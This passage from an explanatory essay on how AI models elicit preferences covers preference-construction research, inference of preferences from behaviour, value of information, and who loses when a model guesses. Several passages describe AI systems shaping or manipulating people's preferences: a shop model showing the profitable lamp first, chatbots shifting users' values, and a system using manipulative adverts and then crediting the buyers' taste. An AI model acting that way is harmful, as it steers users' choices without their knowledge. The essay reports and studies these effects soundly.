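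The interviews also covered people's views on society, which is close to the survey's subject. A two-hour interview about someone's life history would probably reveal much less about which lamps they like. An interview about lamps could be far shorter and more useful to a designer.

### What a more capable model adds

A more accurate prior reduces the average number of questions. In the earlier example of eight unevenly popular living-room styles, a model with the true shares can ask about the most popular style first, then the next, and split the last four evenly. It will need 2 questions on average. A model that assigns all eight styles equal probability will halve the list each time and need 3. The difference equals the 1 bit of divergence between the equal-probability prior and the true shares. However, the one person in 16 who prefers one of the four rarest styles has to answer six questions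 with the more accurate prior, instead of three.

Knowledge of how tastes go together saves more questions. For the room whose thirty choices all follow from one of eight styles, a model that uses this pattern needs only three yes-or-no answers, while one that treats the choices as unrelated needs an answer about each. CAPE shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since its questions helped only when it could use each answer to predict other preferences. A better prior should also let a model identify which preferences can't be predicted from others and need their own questions.

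Better questions make more of the answers informative. In Twenty Questions with animals, BED-LLM raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 8% to 63%, higher than GPT-4o's when it wrote its own questions. GPT-4o reached 93% with BED-LLM. A good method can make up for a weaker model, but a stronger model still does better with the same method. CAPE's statistical component has only about 12,000 parameters, yet it beat an 8-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. In the mathematics tasks, that model had learned to ask every user the same questions, whatever they answered.

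Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small. Current models probably forget fewer stated preferences and can do more of BED-LLM's reasoning without outside help. They may also learn more from open-ended answers, which the planned methods mostly avoid.

A capable model can also get more reliable answers by asking clearer questions. Someone who is unsure what "warm lighting" means may answer almost at random, but could choose confidently between two pictures of their own room. If clearer questions cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, the minimum number of answers needed to get 10 bits falls from 36 to 19.

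## Do questions uncover a preference or create one?

Every count of missing bits so far has assumed that a person has a definite preference before anyone asks about it. H(T | D, C) measures uncertainty about T, so T must have a value. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces doubts about this assumption with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, people might report their preferences with some error, like body temperature, or know them directly, like the multiplication table. Or they might often create them in answering the question, which Slovic thinks the evidence favours. The earlier calculations took the first view, since they treated each answer as a settled value plus noise.

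### Two ways of asking, two opposite answers

If questions only uncover a preference, different ways of asking should give the same result, apart from noise. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this on 173 male students. Each pair of bets contained a safe bet and a long shot that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

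The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

Students who had picked the safe bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, while those who had picked the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time (calculated from proportions in the paper). Carelessness doesn't explain this gap, because it would have produced mistakes in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so a large prize raises the price a lot. In their account, a choice between two bets has no such starting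 point, and the chances of winning count for more.

These bets were imaginary, but real money didn't remove the effect. In a later experiment, 14 students played for cash after seeing every bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. By the same calculation, they still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Slovic recounts that the economists Grether and Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding and found the reversals again. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to answer consistently, though the training may have created the preference they ended up with.

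Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Retesting his choices would have found a stable preference for the safe bet, even though his prices consistently favored the long shot. So an answer that recurs on a retest shows that the person responds consistently to that kind of question, but another kind might get a different answer just as consistently.

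The calculations can still work for this student if T stands for his whole pattern of answers to every kind of question. T then has a definite value, but it takes more bits to specify than a single ranking would, and knowing it doesn't tell us which bet he really wants. Any figure for missing bits should therefore be reported with the kind of answer it concerns. The figures for paintings and faces, for example, are about ratings, and might not hold for how much people would pay or what they would hang on a wall.

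### Choices and reasons that people lose track of

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives grounds for caution about asking people to explain conflicting answers. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

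Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, or at most 26% if everyone who mentioned a swap afterwards is counted. Participants were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Some of the reasons for swapped choices referred to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

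Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with pairs of AI-written answers, the kind of comparison developers use to train models. Fifty people missed 91% of 200 swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

People who miss a swap may still have preferred the first face and not checked what they were handed. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap. The experiments still show that people's accounts of their own choices are weak evidence, and that people don't always challenge a false account. If a model wrongly tells a client "you preferred the darker floor", the client may not object.

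When people are mistaken about what they prefer, their preferences can also change to match the mistake. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen affected their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action. This also changed their later preferences.

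People's reasons can be wrong even when nobody tampers with the choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements with general theories about what makes a thing good, and are right only when the theory happens to fit the case.

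They concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people can never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. People may well be able to observe themselves deciding, but that doesn't help a model much, because a stated reason has to identify what influenced the last choice to be useful for predicting the next one.

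The shoppers also all gave an answer even though the four options did not differ. A choice among four options can have up to 2 bits of entropy, but here none of it was information about the stockings or what the shopper valued in them. A model that treats every answer as evidence of taste would still have recorded a preference.

### What recurs, and what people recognise

The main reply is that people often give similar answers when asked again. Ratings of paintings and faces correlated strongly across a week, and answers to most of the survey questions were fairly stable over a month. People who made up their answers from nothing each time wouldn't be this consistent unless they remembered their earlier answers.

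Critics also argue that psychologists went looking for unusual cases. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on this dispute, summarises the marketing researcher Simonson's view that experimenters overstated the role of construction by using methods that make it likely to appear. He also holds that people have "inherent" preferences, some of them dormant. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that stable preferences are compatible with construction. Someone who works out an answer afresh from the same memories and reactions, in the same way, will usually reach the same result. The missing bits then exist beforehand, in whatever the person builds the answer from.

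Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The shift supports the view that preferences are constructed, while the return suggests that people also have more lasting ones.

People can also recognise what they like without being able to describe it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. All 25 wanted help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation.

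Saracay and colleagues describe this as constructing a preference, but the percentages are equally consistent with discovering one. An experimenter could distinguish the two by showing the same people different examples, or the same examples in a different order. Someone who settled on a high neckline whatever they saw first probably had that preference all along, but if the result depended on the order, the examples had helped create the preference.

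Their benchmark, CoShop, is also closer to discovery than to creation. Its simulated users start out unaware of most of the features that matter, and become aware of them when a model asks, shows or explains. But each user has a hidden target item that fixes all their preferences in advance, and the model cannot change it. T is therefore definite, but the user lacks access to it. This lack of access greatly reduces success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but after five turns of conversation the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time.

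Each view suits some domains. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Prices seem especially easy to influence. When the prizes were things like a restaurant dinner or a week's cinema pass instead of money, the rate of preference reversals, in which people choose one option but price the other higher, fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, people chose between better air quality and a better computer and also priced each, and 41% chose the air but priced the computer higher.

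People are more likely to have settled preferences about familiar things they experience directly, such as food, faces and the light in a room. Furnishing a living room involves both settled and unsettled preferences. A client who hates ceiling lights probably hated them long before anyone asked. But the same client is unlikely to have a settled view of what a handmade rug is worth if they have never bought a rug, and the first price they see may determine it.

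### When the preference forms during the exchange

If the client forms a preference only during the conversation, the missing bits do not exist beforehand, so no corpus or profile contains them, and even a very capable model cannot have them in its prior. The model can still try to predict what the client will come to want, but that preference depends partly on how the model conducts the conversation.

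As a made-up example, suppose a client has no preference between two lamps, and 80% of such clients come to prefer whichever lamp they see first. A model tosses a coin to decide which lamp to show first. The toss reduces the uncertainty about which lamp the client will end up preferring from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so 0.28 bits of the client's eventual taste came from the coin. If a more persuasive presentation raised the 80% to 95%, the coin would supply 0.71 bits. The model would then predict the client's taste much better, but only because its presentation had more influence on that taste.

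The client may enjoy the lamp for years, so later satisfaction doesn't show where the preference came from. A shop whose model always showed the more profitable lamp first could sell more of that lamp and still have happy customers.

A questioner can have this kind of influence without recommending anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on one dilemma, most of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to act as a thinking partner, without promoting any value or suggesting a decision. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models.

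The people who had talked to a model favored personal interests over social ones more than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly two fifths to half of a standard deviation. All three models shifted people in the same direction. How participants perceived the model didn't predict how far they moved. By the next dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had nearly vanished.

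The size of the shift may not carry over to furniture, because value priorities are not tastes and the participants were advising other people. Even a temporary shift can have lasting results if the client orders the sofa before it fades. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute conversations with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect.

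Some researchers conclude that questioners should accept that they help form preferences, and do so carefully. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that people who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air work like architects, helping respondents construct values that may not yet be fully formed. Saracay and colleagues likewise want AI agents to help users construct preferences. Slovic also reports the philosopher MacLean's warning that a doctor who helps form a patient's preference takes on a riskier role than one who merely asks for it, and must avoid dominating the patient. A model could reduce this risk by varying the order of its examples, asking about an important choice in two ways, and telling the client when the answers conflict.

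### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

A model can't identify people's preferences from their behaviour alone, so ignoring what they say doesn't solve these problems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even if the model knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together the two produce the person's policy, π, the full list of what they would do in each situation:

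p(R) = π.

An observer who knows a person's policy π has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R behind it. Every reward function is compatible with π, because a planner that ignores R and outputs π always fits. The observations therefore don't rule out any set of preferences.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't help here. A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly behaves identically to someone who wants the exact opposite and gets every decision backwards. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. Another very simple explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes.

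A realistic account is more complicated because it has to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so behaviour can't determine both. They measure information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, rather than by entropy. They prove their results about simple explanations for any reasonable programming language, but offer the claim that behaviour contains less information as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of known biases and by how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

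Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet, and the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

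The example can also be put in bits (this calculation is not in the paper). Alice wants either to win or to lose, and she trusts either the cards or Bob's manner. If all four combinations are equally likely, identifying hers takes 2 bits. She calls if she wants to win and trusts the cards, or wants to lose and trusts Bob's manner, and folds otherwise. Her call rules out two of the four combinations, which provides 1 bit. But both motives are still equally likely, so the call provides 0 bits about what she wants.

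If the observer instead assumes that nine players in ten judge by the cards, the same call makes it 90% likely that Alice wants the money and supplies 0.53 bits about her motive. Her behaviour is the same, but the assumption about how people think makes it evidence of what she wants.

The main reply to the argument is that people make such assumptions constantly. Most onlookers would say that Alice wants to win, and they would usually agree about simpler cases too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions about which motives are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity and can't come from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough to infer the rest from data.

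A language model has an advantage here because its training text is full of people explaining each other's motives. It can learn what people generally assume, but it or its developers must still decide to rely on those assumptions. They should settle many ordinary cases. For example, someone who returns three bright lamps and keeps a dim one almost certainly likes dim light. The assumptions are less reliable where people differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

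Asking Alice what she wants would help, but her reply is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her preferences only if we assume that people usually know and say what they want. The reversals show where that assumption fails. A student who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot may prefer the safe bet and be bad at pricing, or prefer the long shot and be bad at choosing. Later experiments compared both bets with fixed sums of money and traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. But Slovic notes that "overpricing" here means only pricing it higher than their choices imply, which doesn't show that the choices reveal their true preference.

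The same ambiguity makes a questioner's influence hard to detect afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with the adverts having overridden what the buyers wanted. To choose between these explanations, the system needs evidence of what people wanted before they saw the adverts, or an assumption about which kinds of influence to discount.

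## When is a question worth its cost, and who loses when the model guesses?

Answering questions takes time and patience, so a missing bit of information is worth asking for only if it would improve the result enough to justify the effort.

Decision theorists call the expected gain from an answer its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to the 1960s and use it to decide when a language model should ask. Let b(t) be the probability that the model gives to each possible taste t, and let U(t, a) be how well an action a suits that taste. If the model acts at once, the best it can expect is

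V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(t) U(t, a).

If it first asks a question q, each possible answer y changes its beliefs to b_y, and it can then choose the best action for those beliefs. The value of information is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The model should ask a question if the expected improvement in its action justifies the person's effort in answering, and otherwise act on the information it has. An answer that wouldn't change the action has no value, however many bits it carries.

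Suppose a model has to choose a wall colour and a rug. Half of all clients prefer cream walls and half prefer ivory, but they would give up only one minute to avoid the wrong shade. One client in ten is allergic to wool and would lose two hours returning a wool rug, while a synthetic rug would bother everyone else as much as losing 20 minutes. Without asking about the allergy, the model would choose wool, and clients would lose an average of 12 minutes. Asking prevents that loss, although the answer supplies only 0.47 bits, whereas asking about the walls supplies 1 bit and saves half a minute on average. If each answer takes a minute, only the allergy question is worth asking.

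De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that this definition needs a known decision. A recruiter who asks an open question may learn that the candidate worked at NASA, and nobody could have valued that answer in advance.

The calculation also depends on how much the client minds each kind of mistake, which is itself part of their taste. Dong and colleagues set these stakes by hand, making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. Given these stakes, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. If models have to estimate the value of information themselves, their estimates may differ. When De Lima and Yang had 11 open models score the same pieces of information, the scores from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

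A model can ask far fewer questions if it weighs how much an answer would help against the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested this with simulated users who gave unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. With a small Llama model, the method was almost exactly as accurate as a competing method and asked about half as many questions.

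### Two groups with opposite tastes

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out who gains and who loses when a model guesses. In their model, each person has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. One group starts with "no" for everything and the other with "yes" for everything, and each preference then flips independently with probability p. The system knows p and the sizes of the groups, but not which group a person belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If B of the guesses are wrong, the person's utility is

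U = n − k − B.

Each question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and no questions, half of the guesses are wrong on average and the expected utility is 5. (The expected utilities in this example follow from the paper's formula but don't appear in the paper.) If p = 0.1 and the model asks one question, each of the other nine preferences matches the answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expected number of mistakes falls to 9 × 0.18 = 1.62, and expected utility rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. If p = 0.4, each of the other preferences matches the answer only 52% of the time. The question then prevents 0.68 mistakes on average but subtracts 1 from utility, so expected utility falls from 5 to 4.68. One question is worthwhile only if p is below one third.

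A second question isn't worthwhile even at p = 0.1. It supplies another 0.21 bits about the person's group, but it can't improve the other eight guesses. If the second answer agrees with the first, the guesses stay the same. If it disagrees, the two groups are equally likely, so changing the guesses wouldn't help. The only benefit is that the system no longer has to guess the second preference, which prevents 0.18 mistakes on average.

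When one group is much larger, the system can do well on average by assuming everyone belongs to it. The next table gives the expected utilities when 90% of people belong to the majority, again with ten preferences and p = 0.1. After one question, the system fills in the other nine preferences to match the answer. No other rule does better on average in this case.

| | Majority | Minority | Average |
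|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

The question would raise each minority member's utility from 1 to 7.38 but lower each majority member's by 1.62, and the majority is nine times as large. A system that maximises average utility therefore never asks. With these settings, asking raises the average only if the minority makes up more than about a fifth of users. Park and colleagues show that with a 90% majority and only three or six preferences, asking nothing is best for every value of p.

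People with unusual tastes therefore get poor results, even though one answer would reveal most of what they want. The system's view of the population is correct, and its guesses are as accurate as they can be without asking, so a better-calibrated prior wouldn't solve the problem. This problem is separate from the tendency of default answers to favour common tastes.

A question is more worthwhile when more depends on the answer. With 30 preferences, the same 90% majority and p = 0.02, one question raises average utility from 26.5 to 27.9. So a designer planning a whole flat has more reason to ask whether a client is unusual than a designer choosing a single lamp.

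### Giving more weight to people who do badly

Park and colleagues also consider systems that care about inequality. They replace average utility with

W = E[Σ U^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over users and γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is ordinary total utility, and as γ grows, the people with the lowest utility count for more.

A system that penalizes unequal outcomes may hedge. With two equal groups, ten preferences, p = 0.1 and no questions, guessing "yes" to everything gives one group an expected utility of 9 and the other 1. Guessing "yes" to five and "no" to five gives both groups 5. The average is still 5, but neither group is likely to be very happy with the result, which for a living room might be a bare room with a few cluttered shelves.

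Moderate aversion to inequality can also justify more questions. With 25 preferences, equal groups and p = 0.1, the best number of questions rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5. The system's proposals become more varied, with entropy rising from 1.23 to 2.42 bits, because the system has more answers to respond to. But at γ = 10 the best number drops to two, and under extreme aversion the system should ask nothing.

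This happens because a person's utility can't fall below zero in this model, and a system that optimizes only for the worst outcome minimizes how many people get zero. After any set of answers, exactly one combination of the remaining preferences would make every guess wrong and leave the person with zero. If the system asks nothing, only one combination gets zero, and the system can choose its guesses so that hardly anybody has that combination. Each question doubles the number of possible answer patterns, and so the number of combinations that get zero. If the system asks about everything, the burden of answering cancels the benefit and everyone gets zero.

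### Ten kinds of sushi

Park and colleagues tested the idea on real preferences using a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree chose the questions that gave the most information about all ten, and the system filled in the remaining answers with the most likely values. Each question now lowered utility by only 0.3, compared with 1 for a wrong guess, so utility was 10 − 0.3k − B for k questions and B wrong guesses.

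Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. Asking only one or two gave a lower average than asking none, so a system that judged these questions one at a time would have asked none. As aversion to inequality grew, the best number rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10. Unlike in the two-group model, it didn't fall again under extreme aversion. Each question reduced utility only slightly, so asking all ten left each person with a utility of 7 instead of zero.

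However, the last result is less convincing because of how the test defined preferences. Everyone liked exactly two of the ten kinds, so a system that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" for all ten would have been wrong twice per person. Everyone would then have a utility of 8, which is higher than 7, with no more inequality between people. Nine answers also determine the tenth. (Neither observation is in the paper.) The preference for asking about all ten must therefore come from how the system filled in the gaps. The test still supports the more general claim that the best number of questions depends on how much weight is given to people with poor results.

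The two-group model has other limits, which Park and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Real tastes don't divide into two opposite camps, and some people find questions much more tiresome than others do. In the model, people also answer without error, every preference matters equally, and the system can't ask open questions or ask someone directly which group they belong to.

The most important assumption is that the system's estimate of the population is exact. A language model's corpus overrepresents people who write, so the model may underestimate the size of a minority. Suppose the minority is 30% of users but the system estimates 5%, with ten preferences and p = 0.05. By the same formula, the system's expected utility is 9.05 if it asks nothing and about 8.15 if it asks one question, so it doesn't ask. The actual average utility is 6.8 without the question and would be 8.15 with it. The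 model therefore guesses wrongly about people who are rare in the corpus and also underestimates the value of asking.

### How many questions people put up with

All these results depend on how much of a burden a question is, which researchers have only begun to measure. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and only 17% of that half agreed that answering was extra effort. They were slightly more satisfied than the others (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), and they asked for a different option to suit their tastes after 11% of the model's answers, compared with 19% in the other group.

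People who had answered the assistant's questions also checked its responses less carefully. Zheng and colleagues had planted mistakes in two of every three responses, such as a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the person needed it in one. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The study can't show whether being asked or receiving a tailored response made them less careful. Deciding whether a question is worth asking should take into account this lapse in checking as well as the seconds spent answering.

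People may accept more questions when they care about the result. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) let people discuss their own health concerns with experimental chatbots. One chatbot answered immediately, and another asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of ten participants preferred the one that asked questions first. In the next study, the questions appeared within long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some people hadn't noticed the questions or had thought they were rhetorical.

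Sayres and colleagues then compared a chatbot that showed its questions separately from its answers with an ordinary one. The 130 participants found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The chatbots differed in both layout and questioning, so either could explain the ratings.

People who volunteer for studies may be more patient than ordinary users. *AURA* (2025) reports that 96 real conversations with a chatbot that collected feedback averaged 4.9 exchanges, but 29% of people stopped after one. One question is often enough to clear up a specific ambiguity. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals queried a medical database in ordinary language. The system asked what they meant in 42 exchanges, and 36 of those succeeded after a single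 round.

These figures suggest that a model can ask perhaps two to five questions about an ordinary request, and more when the stakes are high. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, so even five of them provide far less than the 16 to 200 bits estimated earlier for a person's taste in one domain. A model therefore has to pick the most valuable questions, or find a way for people to reveal more with less effort.

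### Correcting a draft instead

One such way is to show people a draft and let them correct what they dislike. If most guesses are right, this takes less effort than answering a question about each choice. But in the example with a 90% majority, a draft based on majority taste would need an average of one correction for a member of the majority and nine for a member of the minority.

Real people also leave many flaws uncorrected, unlike the simulated users described earlier, who criticised drafts very effectively. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write about their political opinions, then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. Participants changed only 23% of these drafts, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own text in 63% of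 cases.

Other people who read both versions thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions and were more confident. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up study, warning people about such distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Some may have accepted the distortion in return for clearer writing. An unedited draft therefore doesn't show that the model guessed every preference correctly.

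Even when people edit a draft, it still influences the result. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results remained closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants still felt the edited texts represented them as well as their own writing did.

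In the study by Röttger and colleagues, giving the model more information beforehand reduced this problem. When the model received only a number for how much the writer agreed with a statement, readers' ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. When it received the writer's full paragraph to rewrite, the difference fell to 4.8 points. Writing the paragraph took much more effort than giving a number, and these results don't show that the improvement was worth the extra effort.

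Corrections also have to arrive in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied AI agents on long tasks and found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. Clarifying the inputs (the material for the task) remained useful until about halfway. After that, clarification of any kind made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. A client can still easily change a drawing of a living room, but the model has to ask about the wool allergy before it orders the rug.
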